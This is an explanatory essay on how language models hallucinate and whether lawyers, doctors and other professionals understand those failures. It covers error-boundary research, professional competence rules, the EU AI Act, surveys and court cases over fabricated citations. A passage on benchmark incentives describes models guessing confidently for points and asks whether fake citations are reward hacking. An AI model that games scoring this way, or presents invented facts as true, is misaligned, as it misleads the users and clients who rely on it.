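# Can ordinary professionals understand how language models fail?

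## What it means to have an accurate picture of a model's failures

A language model is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text and produces an answer piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Lawyers, doctors and other professionals now use such products at work, where they sometimes get false answers in the same confident tone as true ones. Professional rules increasingly depend on users understanding this well enough to guard against it. Researchers can test in experiments whether people with no background in machine learning have this understanding, but "understanding a model's limitations" can mean several things, and a person may have one kind of understanding without the others.

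In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, took on the appeal of a man sentenced to life for murder. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and relied on what it produced. The state's supreme court held him in contempt in September 2026 and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the court found four nonexistent witnesses in his brief, along with false testimony attributed to three other people and misleading accounts of two of the court's own decisions. Aarons admitted that he had not checked the facts or the law before filing.

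He also said that he had not understood how much AI could "hallucinate", or present false or unsupported statements as fact. The justices found this hard to believe, and one of them asked whether he watched the news. But the news about hallucinations had mostly concerned lawyers whose briefs cited invented court cases. Someone who had followed all of it might still have supposed that a model given the transcript would stick to it. That belief would have been wrong, and no excuse for failing to check, but it is different from thinking that models never err.

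### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge body of text until it assigns high probability to the kind of text that people write. In post-training, they refine the model, often to make it more helpful and truthful. When a user asks a question, the model generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each based on everything before it. This process does not require a separate step to check whether the finished sentence is true.

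Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models rarely get them wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this contrast into a proof. They begin with a simpler task, in which a system sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half wrong, and has to sort them. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to do this sorting, so a model that sorts badly will also generate errors. For a model fresh from pretraining they show, roughly, that

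error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

less two corrections. These are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities match those of its training text closely enough. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions a birthday, sorting true from false is a coin toss, with an error rate of one half, and the bound on generating errors climbs towards 100%. The same reasoning covers facts that the training text mentions only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

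A model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They think this happens because developers tune models to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. There are thus two possible causes, a missing fact and a reward for guessing, and the output looks the same to a reader in either case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the proof does not separate the two empirically, and proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that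 have no answer.

Kalai and colleagues attribute a language model's errors to fitting it to the statistics of language. They think the popular idea that a model is "just autocomplete" explains little about these errors, because any human speaker also produces one word at a time.

They also distinguish hallucinations that contradict the outside world from those that contradict the user's own prompt. To illustrate the second kind, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Aarons's brief seems to have had both kinds of error, since it presented testimony at odds with the record he had supplied and misdescribed precedents. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work on one way a model can contradict the material it is given. When researchers asked models whether a claim followed from a passage, the answer could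 depend on whether the claim had appeared in the training text, regardless of what the passage contained. Supplying the right document may well help, but it does not guarantee that the model will report its contents correctly.

### The model and the product around it

Professionals seldom use a model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a description of the components developers must add to turn a model into a working application, such as infrastructure, a user interface and data pipelines. In a product for lawyers, the components might include a search engine, a database of judgments and a program that checks whether each cited case exists. These components affect which errors reach the user. For example, the checking program would catch an invented case but miss an invented quotation from a real one.

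Elrod (2026) observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, an order of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, that the problem now often takes this second form, in which false quotations or statements of law are attributed to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations. The lawyer who signed it blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and named six sources. Four were ordinary legal databases, and the court did not find it credible that the quotations came from them. The other two were generative AI products. The court did not believe her account and fined her $2,500. The two kinds of source can look much alike on a screen, but a database of judgments returns the judge's words, while a generative product composes new ones that may not match them.

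The question "does this model make things up?" is often too coarse to be useful, because the same model may fail differently with search switched on or inside a specialist product. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to models with search and retrieval.

### Mental models and error boundaries

Psychologists call a person's working picture of a system a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as an internal representation that people build by using the system and that their prior knowledge and expectations shape. People use it to predict what the system will do. In the paper's example of a faulty mental model, a programmer believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave alone. The programmer may then end up sending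 confidential data to an outside company. Even a skilled and careful programmer could hold this mistaken belief.

Researchers commonly divide mental models into functional and structural ones. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), a person with a functional model knows how to use the system, and a person with a structural model also knows how it works inside. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies, describes functional knowledge as knowledge of how the system behaves. That seems to include how it misbehaves, which a person can use a system without knowing. The review also found that people's ideas about AI don't fit neatly into these two categories, because many people reason by analogy or picture the system as a kind of person.

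For professional work, the most valuable part of a mental model is the part about failure. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) counts an understanding of a system's limits among the things that a good mental model provides. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this precise with the idea of an error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Their example is a doctor who has to decide whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme. An AI system predicts whether the patient will soon be back in hospital, and the doctor accepts or overrides its recommendation. Write x for the patient's details and h(x) for the recommendation. The error boundary is then a function

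f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F},

which gives T where the recommendation is correct and F where it is not. The doctor has a function of her own,

m : x′ → {T, F},

which gives T for the patients on whom she trusts the system. The mark on x′ is there because she and the system may see different things. She may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the records omit, while the system may have the latest test results. In a companion paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine that after a year of use the doctor has learned to trust the system on elderly patients. Her m is then T for the elderly, and it serves her well as long as f agrees (a new version of the system may change f without her knowing).

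Some boundaries are easier to learn than others. If a system always fails on young patients with low blood pressure, and on nobody else, a doctor can describe its boundary in one sentence. If it also fails on old patients with high blood pressure, she has two rules to remember. If it fails on only nine in ten of the patients a rule describes, the rule will sometimes mislead her. In experiments with a simple game, Bansal and colleagues found that people working with an AI scored better when its errors could be described by one rule rather than two.

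A language model's failures are harder to define than those of the readmission system, which gives one of two answers, each either right or wrong. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* that most research on mental models has used tasks with answers like these, whereas text can be imperfect in many ways at once. Some imperfections don't matter, since a clumsy translation may still contain the fact that the reader needs. The researchers therefore scored translations by whether a program could use them to answer a question correctly. For free text, whether f is T or F depends partly on what the user wants the text for. A summary of a trial might be good enough for deciding whether to take the case but useless for quoting a witness.

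### Too much trust, too little, and calibration

A user's m can disagree with f in two directions. The user can trust a wrong answer and leave the error in the work, or reject a right one and then spend extra time or substitute a worse human judgement. Overtrust means relying on a model more than its accuracy on the task warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less than that. Because both depend on the task, the same person can do both, for example by accepting an invented quotation and then redoing a correct calculation. General advice to trust AI less would help with the quotation but lead to more needless checking.

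Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. Suppose a lawyer is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. She expects 10 errors but gets 30, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If she planned her checking around 10 errors, she planned for only a third of the actual number.

Even if she is well calibrated, she may not know which answers are wrong. Suppose she now puts her confidence at 70% for every answer. She is perfectly calibrated but still has no idea which 30 answers are wrong. A colleague sorts the same answers into two piles of 50, and is 98% sure of each answer in the first pile and 42% sure of each in the second. If 49 answers in the first pile and 21 in the second turn out to be right, he is as well calibrated as she is, but he can look at 29 of the 30 errors by checking only the second pile.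 He has some knowledge of the error boundary that she lacks.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It often leads to overtrust, but it can occur without a mistaken belief. Late on a Friday, someone who knows a model's error rate may still accept an answer without checking it because it looks finished.

### Understanding, predicting and acting

Han and colleagues describe a user's mental model as an understanding of how a system works, when it succeeds or fails, and how to act on its output. These are separate abilities, though people who talk about "understanding AI" often treat them as one.

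One kind of understanding is knowing how the system works. Someone who has followed the argument about birthdays can explain why rare facts are risky, which is useful to a lawyer because facts about most witnesses at a local trial are rare. But this knowledge won't show the lawyer which sentence of a summary is false, and it may even do harm. In an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned how a writing assistant worked produced letters with more grammatical errors than people who had learned only how to use it.

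A user has an accurate picture of a model's failures if they can predict its errors, which requires no theory. A paralegal who has compared a few hundred machine summaries with the transcripts might have an excellent picture without knowing what pretraining is.

Whether the user acts well on the prediction depends on the stakes as well as on the model. In the game that Bansal and colleagues used, a player earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for working out the answer independently. Accepting is worthwhile only if the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be right, because at 80% the expected gain of 3.2 cents equals the expected loss. A larger penalty would raise that threshold. An invented witness in a murder appeal is a far more serious error than a wrong answer in the game, so a lawyer may need to check even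 answers that are very probably correct.

To predict a model's failures and act on those predictions, a user must know that models err, predict where, notice a wrong answer when it appears, keep that knowledge current as models change, and check accordingly. The users who have to do this are mostly ordinary professionals, meaning people trained in a field such as law, medicine or accounting but not in machine learning. Their expertise helps with some errors, and a doctor may spot a wrong dose that a machine-learning researcher would miss. It does not help with all of them. Aarons could not have known from his legal training that "Officer Michelle Amarillo" was invented, though he would have found out by searching the transcript for her name.

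## What competence duties ask users to know

Lawmakers and professional bodies rarely separate the five demands. They write of "understanding", "competence" or "literacy" and leave users and employers to work out which abilities a rule requires. The answer depends on the rule's wording and on whether it requires people to try or to succeed.

### What bar associations expect of lawyers

American lawyers owe their clients competent work under Rule 1.1 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and the states adopt with changes. Since 2012, a comment on that rule has advised lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied the rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee wrote that lawyers must have "a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations"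 of the specific tool they might use, though they need not become AI experts.

The opinion requires a lawyer to know about the specific product she uses, including any search engine or citation checker its developer has attached to it, so knowing that chatbots in general invent cases is not enough. She may acquire this knowledge herself or draw on somebody else's expertise, so a small firm could in principle meet the standard by consulting a person who knows the tool well. Because the tools change quickly, the committee also expects lawyers to keep up with new benefits and risks, for example by reading about legal AI products or attending courses.

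The committee said that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. She may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found the summaries accurate. The committee also thought that a tool built for legal practice may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives her good reason to rely on it.

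This amounts to asking the lawyer to map part of the tool's error boundary for herself. It is sensible advice, but the committee did not say how large the test should be. Suppose there are 5,000 contracts, and the lawyer picks 30 at random and finds all 30 summaries accurate. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%. Her test is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly one in ten, or some 470 bad summaries among the contracts she has not read. The tool may well be much better than that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, she would have to read nearly 300 contracts and find no errors. Even then she would have learned only about contracts like these.

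ABA opinions are advisory, and state bars have issued their own. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, lists opinions from Florida, Texas, North Carolina and Oregon. He thinks their guidance is generally sound but assumes infrastructure that most practices lack. In a large firm, a working group can assess the tools while security staff review the vendors' contracts. A lawyer practising alone has to do all of this herself, and by Walter's count she has about a dozen tasks under Opinion 512 before she chooses a tool.

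The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved by its House of Delegates on 31 October, goes into more detail. Guideline 1A covers competence in using AI tools, and Guideline 3A covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work. Separate guidelines cover the reliability of tools and the accuracy of court submissions. The commentary on competence alone takes up about 19 of the 96 pages. The drafters also recommended periodic updates, so New York lawyers may have to keep up with changes in the guidance as well as the tools.

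The association hopes the guidelines will help keep legal decisions "in human hands", according to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026). The guidelines do not amend the state's Rules of Professional Conduct, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes, but they show firms how the bar's leaders expect the existing duties to apply.

Guideline 9E concerns agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, such as sending an email or filing a document. A lawyer can check a chatbot's draft for errors before anyone else sees it, but an agent may already have acted on an error by the time she looks, so she has to decide in advance what to let it do.

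Two other state bars have approached this decision differently. Under the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance*, the more autonomy an AI system has, the more important it is for the lawyer to supervise it and verify its work. A staff report by Mohebbi and Brewer, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, presented the new version as a replacement for the 2023 guidance that would take account of agentic AI. In *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, Robert (2026) reported on 3 December that under the Florida Bar's draft advisory opinion, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A Florida lawyer would not need to predict an agent's errors on this work, because she could not delegate it however good the agent was. California's approach gives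 lawyers more freedom to delegate, but they need to know more about an agent's likely errors to do it well.

### Duties to take steps and duties to reach a result

French lawyers distinguish a duty to take steps (*obligation de moyens*) from a duty to reach a result (*obligation de résultat*). The first requires a reasonable effort towards a goal, so a surgeon who operates with proper care has not broken it if the patient dies. The second requires achieving the goal itself, so a courier who promised to deliver a parcel has broken it if the parcel never arrives, even if he drove carefully. The difference matters for users of language models, which sometimes fail without warning.

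New York's courts now seem to require lawyers who file papers both to review them carefully and to guarantee that they contain no fabricated material. Part 161 of the court rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026, allows lawyers to use AI in preparing submissions without disclosing it but requires them to review the paper carefully, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026). Legal AI Governance, an unsigned online tracker of such rules, adds that by signing, the lawyer certifies that the paper contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other fabricated AI-generated material. Read literally, that is a promise about the result. Rule 11, which governs filings in the federal courts, is milder because a signature certifies what the lawyer believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

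A duty of result can be strict even for a lawyer who checks conscientiously. Suppose her brief has 40 citations, and after she has checked them, each still has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole brief is free of errors is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one in three such briefs would contain an error. A duty of result is reasonable for invented cases, because she can look up each case in a database to see whether it exists, which should bring the chance of error far below 1%. The duty would be much harsher if it covered every mischaracterisation of a precedent, because she can find those only by reading the decision and thinking about it.

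Read literally, Part 161 also lets a lawyer comply without understanding language models at all. If she looks up every case and quotation, her certificate will be true. A lawyer who understands the model's failures very well still breaks the rule if she fails to check an invented citation, even if she had good reason to trust it. Part 161 regulates the document, unlike Opinion 512, which mainly regulates what the lawyer knows and does.

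### AI literacy in the European Union

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act puts a general duty on organisations, both "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them professionally. A law firm or hospital that gives its staff a chatbot is a deployer. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the article covers chatbots, applies to organisations of any sector and size, and extends to contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf. A firm in New York can also fall under the Act if people in the EU use the output of its AI system.

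From February 2025, Article 4 required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, softened this requirement. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the old and new wording side by side.

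The old wording required an organisation to do its best to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy, but not to guarantee it. Suppose a law firm shows its 50 employees an hour-long video about AI, and in a quiz afterwards 30 of them answer that a model cannot invent testimony once it has the transcript. Under the old wording, the quiz would have been evidence that the level was not yet sufficient and that the firm should do more. Under the new wording, the firm no longer has to aim at a sufficient level, and it can reply that the video supported the development of literacy. A token video might still not be enough, because the firm must take account of what its staff know, the context in which they use AI and the people affected.

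Some of the work has moved to public bodies. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Commission and member states must help organisations comply, especially small and medium-sized ones. The European AI Board, in which the member states sit, must adopt recommendations, including common objectives for literacy.

The EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition does not mention recognising a hallucination, so a person could satisfy much of it by knowing that language models hallucinate and that hallucinations can hurt clients.

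The Bundesnetzagentur gives organisations a good deal of freedom in how they comply. They need no standardised course, outside certificate or AI officer, and authorities will not routinely inspect their measures in advance. The regulator suggests, but does not require, starting with the terms and history of AI and an overview of its technologies, then moving to the technical aspects and risks of the systems in use, and finally to training for particular roles. The early stages would mostly build structural knowledge of how AI works. Any practice at finding the errors a particular tool makes in a particular job would presumably have to come in the later stages.

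Organisations still have to act under the softer wording. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and recommends that organisations keep records of their measures. A firm might therefore comply with Article 4 and still face a claim from a client whose case it damaged.

Article 4 also leaves a gap for professionals who work alone. It requires deployers to support the AI literacy of "staff and other persons" who use AI on their behalf. A lawyer with no employees who uses AI professionally is a deployer too, but on a literal reading she has nobody whose literacy she must support, and her own knowledge is a matter for her bar association.

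### Human overseers of high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. It must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output when they see fit.

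The provider must make this understanding possible but need not ensure that a tired radiologist achieves it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. This comes closer than Article 4 to requiring a result, because a hospital that assigns an untrained person has broken the rule, however many courses it offers. But the Act does not say how to measure competence.

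A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, marking students' work and triaging emergency patients. It also covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. It does not cover a lawyer's research tool, even one that runs on the same model as the judge's. For doctors, the important regulated products are medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

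Most professionals who consult a general-purpose chatbot therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rash does not turn it into a medical device. But a hospital that sets up the same chatbot to triage emergency patients might become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

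These articles do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026) reports. The amended Act also lets the Commission limit certain requirements for some products, including Article 14 but not Article 26, where other EU product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the details.

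### Guidance for doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors in the United States, adopted advisory guidance on AI in April 2024. Each board decides how to use it. Under the guidance, a doctor who chooses to use an AI tool accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. If she follows one, she should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers.

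New York's certificate works in almost the opposite way. A New York lawyer who files an unchecked brief has still certified something true if the brief happens to contain no fabrications. A good outcome does not excuse the doctor, because the boards are concerned with how she reached the decision. In principle, licensing boards could use the guidance to catch poor reliance on AI before it hurts anyone, but somebody would have to examine decisions that turned out well, and the boards mostly hear about those that turned out badly.

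### Which rules make which demands

The table compares the rules with the five demands. "Implied" means that the rule does not mention the ability, but a user could hardly comply without it.

| Rule | Know that models err | Predict where | Notice a wrong answer | Keep knowledge current | Check accordingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (advisory) | Yes | Yes, for the specific tool | Implied | Yes | Yes, depending on tool and task |
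| New York court rule, Part 161 | Implied | No | Implied | No | Yes, for every filing |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, with the employer's support | Partly, through the context of use | No | Not in the text | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, including automation bias | Yes | Yes | Partly, through monitoring | Partly, through the power to override |

All four rules presuppose at least that users know models err, which is the easiest demand to meet. Predicting where they err is harder, and some users will get much more help with it than others. For a high-risk system, Article 13 of the AI Act will require the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. A doctor using such a device would therefore receive a rough description of where it is likely to err. The Act requires no such instructions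 for a lawyer who subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot, although she should understand its limitations under Opinion 512. She can test it on old cases or ask the vendor, who may not answer frankly.

Only Article 14 directly addresses noticing errors. The other rules tend to merge it with checking, which is a different ability. A lawyer can check every citation by looking it up, without suspecting any of them, but to notice a wrong answer she has to see that something is off as she reads it. Noticing matters most when she has no time to check everything, or when there is nothing to look up, as when a summary leaves out the one witness who helped her client. If she can't notice errors, a rule that lets her decide how much to check gives her little protection, because she may check the wrong things.

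Opinion 512 plainly calls for keeping knowledge current. Article 4 does not mention this, but the Bundesnetzagentur treats literacy as an ongoing process and recommends refresher training when systems or their uses change. Neither the opinion nor the agency specifies an interval. A developer may update a model several times between annual courses.

Part 161 is the strictest about checking, since it covers every paper a lawyer files. Opinion 512 calls for "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on how likely the tool is to fail at the task. A lawyer therefore needs some ability to predict the tool's errors before she can know how much checking the opinion requires. If she wrongly believes a tool is reliable on trial transcripts, she may check too little and still think she has complied.

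None of the four rules penalises trusting a model too little, as a lawyer does when she spends an afternoon redoing a calculation that the model got right. However, the ABA's committee thought it conceivable that lawyers would one day have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently, and the Bundesnetzagentur wants organisations to make full use of AI's potential.

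## What users believe about how models work and err

All of these rules are based on the assumption that people who use language models know the models err. That assumption was doubtful for the American public in August 2025, since only about half of adults could say what "hallucination" means in connection with AI. Professionals probably know more, but a lawyer can know that models err in general and still hold a false belief about the product she uses.

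### What the public thinks a chatbot does

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full data released from a survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how. When the pollsters asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer that the pollsters counted as correct, that the system guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned.

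Regular use made almost no difference. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database answer. This is understandable, because a person can use a chatbot every day without seeing anything that would correct a mistaken idea of how it works.

About half of respondents (51%) knew that "hallucination" refers to an AI making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Chatbot users did slightly worse than non-users (49% against 52%). This gap is too small to mean much, though Mishra finds it surprising. About 30% of the sample, some 690 people, used chatbots at least sometimes, and chance alone can produce gaps of up to about five points between groups of that size.

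The 51% is also a rough measure of how many people know that models err. Some people guess on multiple-choice questions, and if those who didn't know the term spread their guesses evenly over the answers, about a fifth of the sample picked the right one by luck and only about three in ten knew it. The question may also miss people who have caught ChatGPT in many mistakes but never learned the term.

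College graduates were more likely than other people to know the word, and white-collar workers were more likely to know it than blue-collar and service workers. Lawyers, doctors and accountants are therefore probably above average, though Mishra gives no figures for particular professions.

### When a chatbot does look things up

The survey's answer key is now partly out of date, because many products run a search before they answer. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to the Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). Someone who knows AI mainly from these summaries is right to think that the system looked something up. She would still be wrong to think that it returned the exact answer, since the model writes new text from the pages the search engine finds. A better survey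 question today would be whether the words on the screen come from a source or from the model.

A senior prosecutor in England, Ravinder Dhillon, recently cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". If the Guardian is right, the search did not prevent the AI from inventing the case, and it may have made the answer look more like something the search engine had found.

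Mishra suspects that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database trust them too much. This is plausible, since a lawyer who thought so would assume that any quotation the chatbot gave her existed somewhere, and would expect a request for a nonexistent precedent to return nothing. But the pollsters' question about databases did not measure trust, and some people who picture a database also know that models make things up.

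### What people learn from the errors they meet

In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university to describe hallucinations they had come across, how they identified them and why they thought models hallucinate (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026). Many described the model as a kind of search engine that invents an answer when it can't find one in its "database".

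This picture is useful for predicting trouble with obscure facts, where the argument about birthdays also predicts it. But it is misleading about well-documented subjects, because it implies that a model with complete data would never err. Other students blamed mistakes in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues proved that models would err even if the text contained no mistakes.

Most of the students attributed hallucination to the way models generate text, and over 40% of the comments that gave this explanation mentioned statistical prediction. The students did much better than the public, but they were about to graduate in computing. They also answered online under their own names, and could have looked up the explanation or asked a chatbot for it first.

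The students were less impressive on how to catch an error. Of 96 usable comments on this, 54% described an impression from reading the answer, such as that it was illogical or too general, and 46% described a check. Nearly a third of the checks relied on the same model. For example, one student asked it how confident it was. Repeating a question can expose a guess, as it did with Kalai's birthday, but a model can also give the same wrong answer each time. Some students pointed out that wrong answers can be very convincing, which is a good reason not to depend on impressions.

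The students' examples also show how experience can mislead. Nearly a quarter of their 87 comments about types of error concerned wrong or nonexistent sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil think these errors are prominent because they are easy to catch, not necessarily because they are the most common. Anyone can search for a reference, while a flaw in an argument may take expertise to see. Suppose a model gets 20 of 200 answers wrong, and its user catches the 8 with invented references but misses the 12 with bad reasoning. She will estimate the error rate at 4% when it is 10%. She will also learn to worry about references and trust the reasoning, where most of the errors are.

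Encountering hallucinations does not seem to make people distrust models altogether. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied the everyday use of 192 people and found no blanket mistrust. People's trust in an answer varied with the risk they perceived, the stakes of the decision, their expectations, their earlier experience, their knowledge of the subject and their intuition that something was off. They describe this as a recursive process, in which trust leads to an experience with the model that then changes the trust.

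This is encouraging, but the study was qualitative, and people can vary their trust from one situation to another without matching it to how often the model is actually wrong, as the user who learned to worry only about references did.

### Do people misjudge what AI can do?

One recent survey gives a more favourable picture of the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, whereas one would expect them to disagree if the public were badly informed about AI.

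Anthropic's staff expected more of AI by 2030 than the public did. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, while only one American worker in 20 thought the same. The staff were also more likely to report large time savings at work. Of the staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who used AI in their jobs.

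The two groups' agreement about what AI can do now counts against the idea that the public is simply ignorant about AI. It is weaker evidence that people know how models fail, because both groups could be wrong, and people's answers about what AI can do may not show what they think it will do when it falls short. Aarons, for example, correctly believed that ChatGPT could summarise a trial, but he misjudged what else might end up in the summary.

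### What lawyers believed about their own tools

Some court records describe users' beliefs in unusual detail. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, used Google's Bard chatbot to look for precedents that might help end his supervised release early. Cohen, who had already lost his law licence, passed three nonexistent cases to his own lawyer, who filed them. He said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and had not known that it could invent cases, according to Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents. In 2025, 45% of Americans reported much the same belief. The judge found Cohen's ignorance surprising but did not punish him, partly because he expected a licensed lawyer to have checked the citations.

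Jacquelene Robinson, one of the lawyers who defended the insurer State Farm in a Los Angeles lawsuit, was mistaken about a particular product. The plaintiff was Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, whose home burned in 2020. In August 2026 his lawyers told the court that they could not find some of the cases cited in State Farm's filings. Robinson then confirmed in a court filing that seven case citations across eight filings "simply didn't exist", according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. Other citations had incorrect titles or came with quotations that were not in the cases. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database.

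Robinson used Irys, an AI tool for legal work. She wrote that she mistakenly thought it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a long-established legal research service, and that it "performed an internal cite check". If she had been right, relying on the citations would have been much more reasonable, because cases from Westlaw would have been real and the check would have been a second safeguard.

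In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa looked at Irys's current documentation. It describes a search of court decisions through CourtListener, a different database, and a separate function for checking that citations exist and are still good law. The company also advertises that customers do not need Westlaw. A lawyer could therefore have a citation checker in her product and wrongly assume it had already run. Brinsa adds that this does not establish which features Robinson had or what she saw on her screen.

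Robinson may have known that language models hallucinate, but that would not have helped her much if she thought the product around the model caught the hallucinations. The Searchlight survey could not have detected this mistake, since someone who answered every question correctly might still have made it. Opinion 512 comes closer to addressing it, because it calls for lawyers to understand the specific tool they use. Vendors do not always make this easy. CalMatters reports that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and his colleagues found that a couple of companies had overstated their claims of hallucination-free citations.

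Kenneth Katel, the lead lawyer on the case, did not know that Robinson had used AI, so he had no occasion to apply whatever he understood about language models.

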